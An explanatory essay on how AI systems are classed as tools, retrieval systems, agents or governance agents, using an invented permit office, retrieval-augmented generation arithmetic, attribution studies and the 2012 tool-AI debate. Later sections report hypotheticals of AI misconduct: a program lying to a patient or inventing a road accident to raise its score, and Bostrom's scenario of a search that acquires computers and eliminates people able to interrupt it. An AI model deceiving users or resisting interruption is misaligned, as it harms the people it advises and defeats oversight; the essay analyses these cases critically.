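# AI as a tool, a retrieval system or a governance agent, and why the categories are disputed

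## What tool, retrieval system, agent and governance agent mean

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, companies and public bodies have found many uses for large language models, which are computer programs that take in text and produce more text. People describe the resulting systems in four main ways. A tool serves its user's purpose and has no purpose of its own. A retrieval system finds stored items that match a query and returns them or an answer built from them. An agent selects and carries out actions to pursue a goal. A governance agent is an AI system that makes, applies or enforces decisions that bind the members of a community, institution or state.

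The four terms describe different aspects of a system. "Tool" refers to what the system is for, "retrieval system" to how it produces its output, "agent" to whether it pursues goals, and "governance agent" to what power someone has given it. All four can therefore be true of one system, although writers often treat them as rivals, as if an agent could not also be a tool. *Govbot* (Schneider, 2026) presents a program for online communities that reads a constitution in ordinary language, runs proposals and elections under it, and carries out administrative actions. Schneider's notes on the first version list retrieval from the constitution, an "agentic" design and moderation powers on the social network Mastodon. The program is also a tool in the plain sense for a community that installs it for its own ends.

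Two American law-review articles use the word "tool" in different senses. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, writes that AI agents are "not mere tools, but actors", while Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, write that they "are tools". Both articles discuss the same products, including Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, and they disagree very little about what the software does. Kolt uses "tool" for something that a person applies to a narrow task and keeps more or less fully under control. Desai and Riedl use it for an instrument that extends a person's capacity, in contrast to a human representative, who extends the person's legal standing. A system that books a flight with nobody watching is therefore a tool in their sense but not in Kolt's. It also meets the definition by purpose, provided that it serves only the traveller's purpose. The philosopher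 Nicholas Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, holds that all current AI agents act for purposes that come from outside, whereas living things have purposes of their own. If Shea is right, today's AI agents are also tools under the definition by purpose.

### Language models, tool calls and the agent loop

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that might come next. The surrounding program picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Chai and the philosopher Railton describe most current AI systems as "essentially token-prediction machines", while granting that these systems show some ability to generalise to new applications. On its own, a model produces text and cannot send an email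 or open a file.

A tool call is the device that connects the text to the world. The developer gives the model a list of functions, such as a database search, a web request or an email program, with a description of each. When the model's output names one of these functions in an agreed format and supplies the inputs, ordinary software outside the model runs the function and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. (Engineers call the functions "tools". This is a narrower use of the word than the one above, and it means that a system can have tools and be one.)

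In an agent loop, the model chooses an action, the program runs it and returns the result, and the model chooses again, until the task ends or the program reaches a limit on steps or cost. "Chooses" here means only that the model's output determines the next step. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) similarly defines an AI agent as a system that receives a task in ordinary language and carries out a series of actions, with a language model determining their kind, order and number as it goes. Its example is a financial agent that queries a database, fetches market data, runs a calculation and emails the result. A conventional script could do all of that, but its programmer would have fixed the order beforehand. In an agent loop, a failed database query can lead to a different second step that no programmer specified.

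Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, collects some of the rival definitions of "agent". The AI company Anthropic reserves the term for systems in which a language model directs its own process and its use of tools. LangChain, which makes software for building such systems, requires only that a model decide which part of an application runs next. Read literally, this definition includes a program that calls a model once to decide whether a customer's message should go to billing or repairs. The computer scientist Andrew Ng says a single prompt to a model is clearly not an agent, while a system that plans, uses tools and works through many steps clearly is, with a grey zone between them.

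Bent's own proposal sets three minimum conditions for an agent. The system must change its environment in a lasting and observable way, pursue an objective through several planned steps, and keep some record of its environment's state between interactions. A basic chatbot does not meet these conditions, and neither do image classifiers or the protein-structure program AlphaFold, which Chai and Railton mention as systems people do not usually call agents, since they only predict and categorise. But Bent's conditions may exclude too much. They also require goals to adapt to the environment rather than stay fixed, and on a strict reading this rules out a chess program whose only aim is to win. Desai and Riedl use such a program as their clear example of a rational agent.

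Chai and Railton use "agency" for a process and "agent" for a system whose internal organisation makes it capable of that process. So "Is this language model an agent?" is a badly formed question until someone specifies the rest of the system.

### An invented example: the permit office

Suppose that a city permit office runs one language model. The office, the city and the resident who wants to build a garage beside her house are all invented. The office can set the model up in four configurations:

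- A: The resident types a question. The model matches it against the permit rules, and the program shows her the relevant passages word for word.
- B: The program fetches the same passages, and the model writes her an answer from them, with citations.
- C: The resident asks for an application to go in. Through an agent loop the system looks up the rules, takes the plot's boundaries from the land register, asks her how high the garage will be, fills in the form and files it.
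- D: The model reads applications and grants or refuses permits. Its verdict takes effect without an official's signature.

The configurations use the same model but differ in the software around it and the standing the city gives its output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists among its requirements for a well-governed system that a model's output is not a decision and a decision is not an action. The permit office example shows why one would want to keep the three apart. In configuration B, the sentence "a garage of this height needs a permit" is output, and the resident decides what to do about it. In configuration C, an output that names the filing function becomes an action because the loop executes that function. In configuration D, the word "refused" becomes a decision because the city has ruled that it counts as one. If a student ran the same program at home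 on copies of the applications, it would produce the same word, but no one would be refused a permit.

Configuration D might not involve a loop, since the model could read each application once and produce a single word. By most of the engineering definitions, it would then be less of an agent than configuration C, which only fills in forms, even though it would have far more power over the resident.

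### Two old senses of "agent"

The word "agent" comes from the Latin *agere*, to do. Long before computers, it could mean an actor, someone who does things of their own accord, or a representative, someone who does things for another person, whom lawyers and economists call the principal. Computer scientists have mostly started from the actor. Kolt quotes a 1996 definition by Stan Franklin and Art Graesser, in which an autonomous agent senses its environment and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda".

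In law, an agent is a representative. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American common law, defines agency as a relationship of trust in which one person agrees that another shall act on her behalf and under her control, and the other consents to do so. Economists use the term more broadly, for almost any delegation of work, including cases the *Restatement* excludes, such as company directors acting for shareholders.

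The two senses of "agent" can conflict. *Learning Agency in an AI World*, in Ivey Business Journal, describes a conference at Western University in Ontario where the computer scientist Dan Lizotte recalled the psychologist Stanley Milgram's "agentic state", in which people simply carry out someone else's wishes. Lizotte observed that in everyday speech "agency" often means autonomy, which is nearly the opposite. The conflict seldom causes trouble with human beings, because a person can be an agent in both senses at once. An estate agent represents the seller, but she also has a will of her own and agreed to take the job.

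Software need not combine them. Configuration C acts for the resident in the everyday sense, but it has not consented to do so, and the legal definition requires consent. Desai and Riedl make the same point about AI agents in general, which people build and launch without any mutual agreement. The *Restatement* accordingly classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt notes that it adds the words "at present", and that it cites only one article in support and omits earlier scholarship that disagrees, so its position is less secure than it looks. It is also unclear who the principal would be. *AI Agents are not ready* contrasts the single principal behind a human agent with the several parties who shape an AI agent's behaviour, including the firm that trained the model, the firm that hosts it, the developer and the user. In the permit office, the resident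 instructs the system but the city runs it.

Filing forms on the resident's behalf does not mean that configuration C has a will of its own, and working unsupervised does not mean that it owes the resident a representative's loyalty.

Desai and Riedl accuse several legal scholars of this kind of mistake. They call it the "duck test", the argument that the law should treat software as an agent because it looks and behaves like one. The criticism has some force against Jonathan Zittrain, whom they cite as calling for the word "agent" to be taken in its "legal and social sense". It seems less fair to Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, because the title of their article already describes AI programs as agents without intentions.

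### Moral agency, consciousness and legal personhood

Calling a system an agent, in the sense of something that acts in pursuit of a goal, does not settle whether it has moral agency, consciousness or legal personhood. Moral agency is the capacity to be held morally responsible for what one does. To be conscious is to have experiences. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law, which includes owning property, making contracts and appearing in court as a party. Something can have one of these properties without having all three. A newborn baby is conscious and is a legal person, but nobody holds it morally responsible for what it does. A company is a legal person, but few people think it feels pain. A robot vacuum cleaner presumably has none of the three properties, yet Chai and Railton see little reason to deny it "some title to being an agent".

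Much of the technical and legal literature observes these boundaries. Kolt sets aside moral agency and legal personhood and uses "AI agent" only for a technical capacity to plan and execute complex tasks with little human involvement. Bent uses "agenticness" to avoid the philosophical weight of "agency". Desai and Riedl quote Yonadav Shavit and colleagues, who distinguish agenticness from consciousness, self-motivation and moral patienthood (the status of a being whose interests count morally) in a 2023 paper published by OpenAI. The law firm Thomsons points out in *Agency reimagined* that AI agents can act autonomously but cannot owe duties, enter into contracts or be sued in their own name. If configuration C files a false statement, the resident or the city may have to answer for it, but configuration C itself cannot be sued.

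Having separate words for agency and consciousness does not prove that the two are unconnected. A philosopher may still hold that only something with experiences could really have a goal, and so that agency requires consciousness. That claim needs an argument, and the fact that a program books flights or files forms is not evidence for or against it.

### Three uses of "governance agent"

"Governance agent" has no settled definition. Writers use the term for at least three kinds of system: an AI official, a bot that runs an online community, and an AI system that oversees other AI systems.

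*The Agent Behavior* (2025) proposes overseers, which it calls "governance agents", to monitor and regulate other, task-performing agents from start-up to the end of their work. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) distinguishes the large body of research on AI in decisions about people, such as bail, credit and child protection, from the newer question of whether AI systems should help to govern AI. In what follows, "governance agent" covers the official and the community bot, which both exercise power over people directly, but not the overseer.

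Configuration D is an AI official. The best-known real candidate is Diella, which Albania formally named Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025). An AI official does not need such a title, and it can work inside a government department without holding any power in its own name. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that a register record the officer who holds the statutory power and the acts she has delegated to the AI agent, and that anything the statute reserves to her go back to her before the agent acts. Under such a scheme, the permit office might let the model approve routine garage applications and send every refusal to a named official.

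Schneider gives the fullest sketch of the community bot in *Constitutional agents for online governance*, which imagines a social platform where each community has a bot with administrator powers. The founders write a constitution, a plain-language document that serves as the bot's programming. It can contain both exact rules, such as the vote needed for an amendment, and looser reflections on the community's values. The bot then works out how to apply the constitution with whatever features the platform has. Schneider comes to the idea reluctantly, after years of preferring software that follows fixed rules. He also allows that a constitution might give all authority to one person, in which case the bot would be a governance agent only in name, because that person would do the governing.

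## How retrieval turns into answering

In the permit office, configuration A quotes the rules and configuration B writes an answer from them. Both begin with a search, so both could naturally be described as only looking things up. Some writers describe a language model without search in much the same way, comparing it to a library.

### Indexing, scoring and selection

Much of the work in a search happens before anyone asks a question. A program splits the documents into passages and builds an index so that it can later find matching passages without rereading everything. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages. A small language model turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers. Its developers had trained it to produce well-matched vectors for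 a question and a passage containing the answer.

When a question arrives, a companion model turns it into a vector too. The program scores a passage by multiplying each number in the passage's vector by the corresponding number in the question's vector and adding the results. Older methods such as BM25 score a passage by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight.

Suppose the resident asks, "Do I need a permit for a garage 3.5 metres high?" Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Here the question's vector is (2, 1), and the index holds three passages.

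| Passage | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "A garage more than 3 metres high needs a permit." | (0.8, 0.4) | 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.4 = 2.0 |
| "A garage on farmland needs no permit." | (0.3, 0.4) | 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.4 = 1.0 |
| "The permit office opens at nine." | (−0.1, 0.2) | 2 × (−0.1) + 1 × 0.2 = 0 |

The program sorts the passages by score and returns the best *k* of them. If *k* is 2, the resident sees the rules on height and farmland but not the opening hours. The program has added a ranking and a selection that are not in the rulebook, and either can mislead her. If it returned only the farmland rule, she might build without a permit even though the sentence she read was accurate. Still, the city wrote every sentence on her screen, so it is fair to say that configuration A only looks things up.

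### Writing an answer from the passages

Lewis and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented generation, the method behind configuration B. They joined the search to a second, larger model that writes the answer, and described the whole with one formula:

p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) p(y|x,z)

Here *x* is the question, *y* is a complete answer and *z* is a passage. The sum runs over the *k* passages that the search returned, and it is approximate because it leaves out all the others. The term p(z|x) is the weight of a passage given the question. The program calculates the weights by raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so that the weights add up to 1. The term p(y|x,z) is the probability that the model writes answer *y* given the question and passage *z*. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the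 tokens before it.

In the example, the scores of 2.0 and 1.0 become 7.39 and 2.72, which gives the height rule a weight of 0.73 and the farmland rule a weight of 0.27. Let *y* be "Yes, you need a permit." Suppose the model writes this with probability 0.9 when it has the height rule and 0.2 when it has the farmland rule. The answer's overall probability is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.2, or about 0.71. If the search had swapped the two scores, the same model would have given this answer with a probability of only 0.39.

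A variant of the method recalculates the weighted sum for every token, so that one sentence can draw on several passages. Lewis and colleagues examined the weights as it wrote a quiz question that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* and *A Farewell to Arms*. One passage had most of the weight when the model began the first title, and another did when it began the second. After the first token of each title, the weights evened out across the passages. The model could finish the titles from what it had learned in training. Many later systems drop the weighted sum and put all the passages into the model's input.

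Configuration B writes the answer in its own words, so it makes claims of its own. The rulebook requires a permit for any garage more than 3 metres high. To tell this resident that their 3.5-metre garage needs one, the system has to recognise that 3.5 is more than 3. The answer can also be false when every passage is true, and adding citations does not rule that out. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8 per cent of those for which no retrieved passage contained the correct answer. A system that could only copy out parts of passages would have scored zero on these.

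The description "it only looks things up" is therefore no longer true at this step, unless the model happens to copy a sentence unchanged. Configuration B runs one search, using the resident's own words, and then writes an answer, so it is still not much of an agent.

### When the model writes the queries

In more recent systems, the model determines whether to search and what to search for. In *ReSearch* (2025), the model writes its reasoning as text, with any search query enclosed in a pair of markers. The query works as a tool call. Once the results come back, the model may write another query or an answer.

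In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards successful attempts and adjusts the model to make similar ones more likely. The reward depended on the final outcome, so nobody had to label good and bad queries. The model was not trained to reproduce the retrieved text, since it had not written it. Across seven sets of questions, the method beat several versions of retrieval-augmented generation by 41 per cent with a model of 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and by 20 per cent with one of 3 billion. The survey *Reasoning RAG via System 1 or System 2* (2025) describes what such a model learns as a policy for interacting with the search engine.

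In the permit office, the search might return a rule that garages in the conservation area need separate approval. The resident has not mentioned a conservation area and may not know there is one. A model of this kind could next write a query for the area's boundaries. It would then also be choosing what to find out, based on what the previous search returned.

This is an agent loop with searching as its only action. It nearly meets the definition in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), in which agents act, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt how they act. But it fails Bent's test, because reading the city's maps makes no lasting change outside the system. The textbook's definition seems the better guide here. A research assistant who spends a day reading in an archive has acted, even without moving anything, and a poor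 choice of what to look for can ruin the work.

### Language models as libraries

The library comparison applies even to a model without a search engine. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025, in *Science*) argues that large models should be seen as a technology that gives people access to what others have written and thought, not primarily as intelligent agents. On this view, someone who uses a chatbot to write a cover letter is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier job applicants. Cosma Shalizi, one of the paper's four authors, writing as CRS (2025), says that language models are "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) calls ChatGPT a "library-that-talks", though it reaches the phrase through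 an argument about agency.

Language models write new sentences, but this does not refute the *Science* article, because Farrell and colleagues say that models reorganise and transform what people have written, which a library catalogue does not. They also compare models to markets. A price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number and loses most of the detail, and a model condenses a vast body of text in a similar way.

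Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain how a new sentence could still get its meaning from human writers under the library view, which they call "bibliotechnism". A photocopied biography refers to Shakespeare only because the biographer did, so its meaning is derivative. A program that replaces the names in human sentences with other names might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The sentence is new and false, but it makes sense, and that sense comes entirely from the people who wrote the original and used the name. Lederman and Mahowald argue that much of what language models write is derivative in this way, because it depends on which combinations of words made sense in the training text.

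Lederman and Mahowald then raise a difficulty of their own. They told GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and state true facts under the new name. It produced "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, joined the Committee of Public Safety and died by execution. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, yet presumably nobody had used it for him before, so the reference cannot come from the training text. Lederman and Mahowald argue that it doesn't come from the person who wrote the prompt either, because the name would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had produced the same prompt. This argument appeals to an intuition that a bibliotechnist might not share.

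### Tracing answers to training documents

If a model literally retrieved its answers, researchers should often be able to trace them to particular training documents. The market comparison does not predict this, since nobody can trace a price to one buyer. Tracing studies therefore test Shalizi's phrase better than they test the *Science* article as a whole.

Models do contain whole texts in some cases, and when they reproduce those texts, it is hard to object to the word "retrieval". Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and measured the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* almost entirely, and it reproduced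 nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the book's first few words.

Shorter matches are harder to interpret. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that finds word-for-word overlaps between a model's answer and its full training data of 4.6 trillion tokens. When a model correctly answered a competition problem, the program found one step of the calculation, the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, verbatim in the training data. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document need not have caused the answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the program to moral judgements and found little overlap. Of the matching tokens, 86 per cent were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1 per cent in its decision. The 1 per cent figure may mean very little, because a decision is usually much shorter than the reasoning before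 it.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how individual training documents affect a model's answers. They estimated how the probability of an answer would change if a document counted for slightly more in training, because removing each of millions of documents and retraining the model every time would take too much computation. For each of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, they ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line.

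For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55 per cent of the time with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger. For the reasoning questions, it appeared twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, documents further down the ranking contained answers to individual steps, so the answers were not simply missing from the data. The influential documents for the slope questions often showed how to calculate a slope, in a formula or in code. The same documents tended to be influential for many different slope questions. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning is "unlike retrieval" and draws on procedures learned from many documents.

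The researchers acknowledge that the 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data, and that the models may have relied on rare documents outside that sample. They also acknowledge that the study did not cover the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points to a problem with EK-FAC, the tracing method that Ruis and colleagues used. Yu, Wang and colleagues trained a small model further on invented facts, so that they knew which documents had taught it each one, and then tested several tracing methods. EK-FAC ranked the right document first about 70 per cent of the time when a single document taught each fact, but it recovered only 45 per cent of the documents when 50 differently worded ones did. In a harder task with invented sorting rules, no method in EK-FAC's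 family recovered more than 32 per cent, while plain word matching with BM25 did well.

Part of the problem is that the standard calculation multiplies a token's contribution by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model already gives that token. If the model is 99 per cent sure of a token, the token keeps only a hundredth of its weight, even when it is the word that states the fact. When Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, recovery rose by 35 to 72 percentage points.

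This problem may weaken the contrast that Ruis and colleagues found. A trained model predicts the "3" after "7 − 4 =" with near certainty, and simple sums appear in many more documents than the year a particular library opened. EK-FAC may therefore be worse at finding the sources of sums than the sources of facts, and some of the missing answers may have been influential after all. The problem less easily explains why the same documents about slopes kept coming up for different questions. Ruis and colleagues also checked their method on a smaller scale by removing influential documents and retraining, and accuracy fell further than when they removed documents at random.

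Other methods also often miss the right document. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine models further on a known collection of documents, then looked for the document that best supported each response. The strongest standard search method placed the right document in its top ten 37.3 per cent of the time, and a ranking model trained for the purpose did so 52.2 per cent of the time.

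Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, changed the training data and retrained the model rather than relying on estimates. In one part of the data for the open model Olmo-3-7B, 83 per cent of the artificially produced worked solutions began with "Okay". Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that part, trained the model on it, and then forced its responses to begin with "Chicken". The model scored 37.2 per cent on a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 2.4 per cent for a model trained on the unedited data and also forced to begin with "Chicken".

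"Chicken" leads a model to a way of working through problems, which the model then has to apply to the problem in front of it. A defender of the library view could compare the word to a shelf mark, but that comparison covers only finding the method, because applying it is not lookup. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) separates these two steps. Its system takes procedures from existing worked solutions, stores them and fetches suitable ones while a model is reasoning, which improved results in mathematics, science and coding.

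### New theorems

Proving a new theorem is especially hard to describe as lookup, because there is no existing proof to find. If a model writes an apparent proof in a formal language, a computer can check every step, but a successful check shows only that the proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to judge whether that statement matches the theorem as mathematicians understand it and whether the result is new.

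If the theorem turns out to be new, the model can't have found a complete proof in its training data, though it may well have found pieces of one there, as Liu and colleagues' competition example suggests. Mathematicians also build proofs from known results, but nobody calls that retrieval, because the hard part is choosing the results and fitting them together. Shalizi's phrase would then describe too little of what the model did. The broader claim in *Science* would be easier to defend, since a market can also arrive at a price that no trader knew beforehand. A new proof also wouldn't show that the model is an agent, since a pocket calculator doesn't look up its answers either, and few people would call it an agent.

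## From recommending an action to carrying it out

A program that works out something new may still leave every action to a person. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that such a program is a different and much safer kind of system. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studied how to keep people safe from a future AI more intelligent than they are. Karnofsky complained that the institute took for granted that such an AI would be an agent.

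### Google Maps and the last step

Karnofsky's example of a tool, in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), is Google Maps. The program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result.

| Step | Tool mode | Agent mode |
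|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calculate which action scores highest on a chosen measure, given the data | The same calculation |
| 2 | Show the user that action, its likely effects and other high-scoring actions | Carry out the action |

This use of "tool" is narrower than the definition by purpose. A driverless taxi that only takes passengers where they ask to go may have no purpose of its own, but it runs in agent mode. Configuration C in the permit office also runs in agent mode, because it files the resident's form. If it filled in the form and left her to send it, it would be in tool mode, although nearly all the work would be the same.

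Karnofsky also separates tools from "oracles". In the discussions he had seen, an oracle was an agent that people had confined to answering questions, and its own goal might give it a reason to deceive them. A tool might misread a question and rank the wrong route first, but it would have no reason to deceive anyone.

Karnofsky's argument needs three premises. First, programmers must be able to separate the calculation from the execution, which he thought they could do with nearly all existing software. Second, the display must not be designed to get the user to do something, and it must be readable enough for her to judge the result. Third, she must really make the decision. Karnofsky was less sure that the first premise would hold for every future AI, though he found it intuitive that intelligence involves listing and scoring actions before doing any of them.

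Some people had told him that a tool would need to take actions to collect data. He replied that it could work with the data it had, or fetch more through a short list of safe actions, and explain to its users when it needed anything else.

### The difficult parts of a recommendation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He started from Karnofsky's code sketch of a program that goes through all possible actions, predicts and scores the outcome of each, and reports the best action. Yudkowsky objected that the sketch left four things unexplained: how the program knows what the user wants, how it predicts consequences, how it finds a good plan without trying every plan, and how it explains the plan. An agent would need the first three as well, so having the program report a plan instead of carrying it out would not remove most of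 the difficulty.

His example for the third is the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can count the moves in a given solution, but it took researchers about thirty years to produce a program that could solve any position in at most 20. On harder problems, a program will find only some of the good plans, and its recommendation will depend partly on which ones its search method reaches.

The fourth difficulty particularly affects tools. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a move, the full answer is a tree of billions of continuations, so a useful explanation has to leave most of it out. Yudkowsky adapts a commenter's example of how choosing what to tell the user could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program tells him that he will soon die of it, and he kills himself. The disease is gone at no cost, and the prediction was accurate. If the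 programmers score the program on good outcomes instead of accurate predictions, it might tell the patient something false because his believing it would lead to a higher score.

The patient's case requires a program that chooses its words by their predicted effect on the listener. In the comments under Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky proposed printing the plan by a fixed procedure instead. Yudkowsky doubted that a fixed procedure would select the right information to print. In his example, there are two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, and one of them destroys her music collection. A program with no information that she values music may not mention the loss, while one that lists every effect will never finish. Karnofsky pointed out that Google Maps has a useful display even though he could not follow its raw calculations. Yudkowsky thought the comparison was weak because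 a route planner is much simpler than a human brain.

The music example shows that a tool can mislead people by omission, but not that it would have a reason to deceive them. Such omissions are a serious problem if people rely on the tool for decisions they cannot check. Yudkowsky was also right that Karnofsky overstated how much software works like Google Maps, since a car, for example, adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's approval.

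### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted possible AI designs into four kinds in *Superintelligence* (2014). An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, whereas a sovereign acts on an open-ended mandate without waiting. A tool, in Bostrom's sense, is not built to pursue goals. An oracle and a tool could therefore give the same answer but arrive at it differently.

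Bostrom doubted that very capable tools would stay tools. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, quotes the relevant passages in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (first published in 2016). To solve a hard problem, software may have to plan its own search, including which methods to try, what data to gather and how to use its computing power. Bostrom argued that if the search were powerful enough, the plan might begin with acquiring more computers and eliminating the people who could interrupt it. He concluded that it would then be better to build an agent openly, so that the programmers could see its goals.

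This scenario requires a search capable of finding such a plan and some means of carrying it out. A program with fixed computing time and no network connection has no obvious means of doing so. A program that can rent more computers does, and it can act during the calculation, before it displays anything, so Karnofsky's two steps would no longer be separate.

### Usefulness and learning

Branwen gives two reasons to expect agents to replace tools. One is economic. Suppose the permit office's program takes five minutes to process an application and an official takes another five to check it. Making the program infinitely fast would only halve the total, because the official would still need her five minutes. A firm that trades shares in microseconds has no time for such a check. People also get worse at checking as programs improve. In a form of chess that pairs people with programs, the humans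 helped at first, but from about 2007 their mistakes, some as trivial as clicking in the wrong place, increasingly decided games.

This argument works only if the gain in speed outweighs the mistakes that a person would have caught, and if the law allows buyers to choose. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may delay agents, but he expects the pressure to continue.

His other reason is that agents learn better. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from records of human Go games. It then played against itself, reached positions that weren't in those records, and improved from professional level to better than any human player. By contrast, a robot arm that learned only from recordings of random movements would have hardly any examples of a successful grip to learn from.

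But Branwen counts many things as actions, including giving more weight to some parts of an input and computing for longer on hard questions. A route planner could do both and still leave the driving to a person, and AlphaGo could do both and display its move for a person to play. His examples show that a system benefits from choosing its own data and computations, but not that it must also carry out its recommendations.

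Branwen adds a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools, because an agent can always choose only to communicate and so match any tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, which may be difficult to learn in practice. *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, attributes common failures of AI agents to poor decisions about when to reason and when to call an outside tool, and argues that needless calls can hold back the development of their reasoning. The proof also covers only performance, and an agent that gives advice as well as a tool does can still cause damage that the tool can't.

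Branwen questions whether Google Maps is a tool. He assumes that Google continually tests versions of it on users to increase its use, so that in effect it maximises web traffic and advertising revenue. He calls it a "secret agent", meaning an agent with a hidden reward function. Its directions also affect traffic on the roads. If enough drivers follow them, sending each one down the fastest road can make traffic worse for everybody.

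His example of YouTube is better documented. YouTube replaced a system that predicted which video a viewer would watch next with one trained by reinforcement learning, which took account of later effects. In a 2019 talk, the lead researcher called it the site's largest single improvement in two years and said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". The system recommends videos and viewers decide whether to click, so by Karnofsky's second step it is a tool. Yet its developers trained it to change what viewers do, and Karnofsky's argument assumed that a tool's display would not be designed to do that.

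### Bounded services and honest advice

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that general intelligence can take the form of many services rather than one general tool or one general agent. Each service would have a limited task, such as translation or engineering design, and one would develop new services. Agents would be one product among others, and progress in AI would not depend on them.

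He also distinguishes two ways of optimising advice, which helps with both YouTube and Yudkowsky's patient. In an invented example of the difference, Route A saves a driver 10 minutes, but it looks odd on the map and only 40 per cent of drivers would take it. Route B saves 6 minutes, and 90 per cent would take it.

| What the program displays | Minutes saved if the driver takes the route | Share of drivers who take it | Average minutes actually saved |
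|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10 | 40% | 4.0 |
| Route B | 6 | 90% | 5.4 |
| Route A with a false report of an accident on B | 10 | 95% | 9.5 |

A program scored on the second column recommends route A and gains nothing by lying, since its score does not depend on the driver's reaction. A program scored on the last column does best by inventing an accident. Karnofsky's claim that a tool has no reason to trick anyone is therefore plausible for the first program but false for the second, even though both only display a route.

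Drexler concedes that competition may favour systems that produce "perversely appealing messages". A company that earns money when people follow its advice would be tempted to use the last column. Drexler is more optimistic than Branwen about the demand for agents, and thinks competition gives people little incentive to hand over strategic decisions. He thinks human oversight of a design adds value, and that people can guide and monitor a process without taking part in every step.

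Branwen and Drexler may not disagree much here. Branwen's strongest examples are fast, repetitive decisions such as share trades, and a firm could automate all of those while its directors still decided which markets to enter. Drexler also has to assume that a large collection of limited services will not behave like an agent when people connect them. He lists the conditions for avoiding this as a topic for further study.

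### What language models settled

Developers later took a route that neither side discussed in 2012. They trained models to predict text, found that these could write code and plan journeys, and put them in agent loops. A text predictor contains no instruction to carry anything out, so its wide range of abilities fits Karnofsky's view that general usefulness does not require an agent. The permit office's single model can answer questions in configuration B and file forms in configuration C, which also fits his view that programmers can separate calculation from execution.

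Programmers who can leave out the step of carrying out an action can also add it. A commenter on Karnofsky's objection wrote in 2012 that anyone with the technology for a general tool would also have the technology for a general agent, and would want one just as much. The agent loop supports this, and products such as Operator are what one would expect from Branwen's economic argument. This weakens Karnofsky's position less than it may seem, because he had considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals, and replied that the remedy would be to stop them from launching unsafe ones.

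The evidence on Branwen's learning argument is mixed. Search-R1 showed that training models to write their own search queries improved their answers. But these models used the results only to answer questions, so the gain came from choosing what to read and did not require any power to change things.

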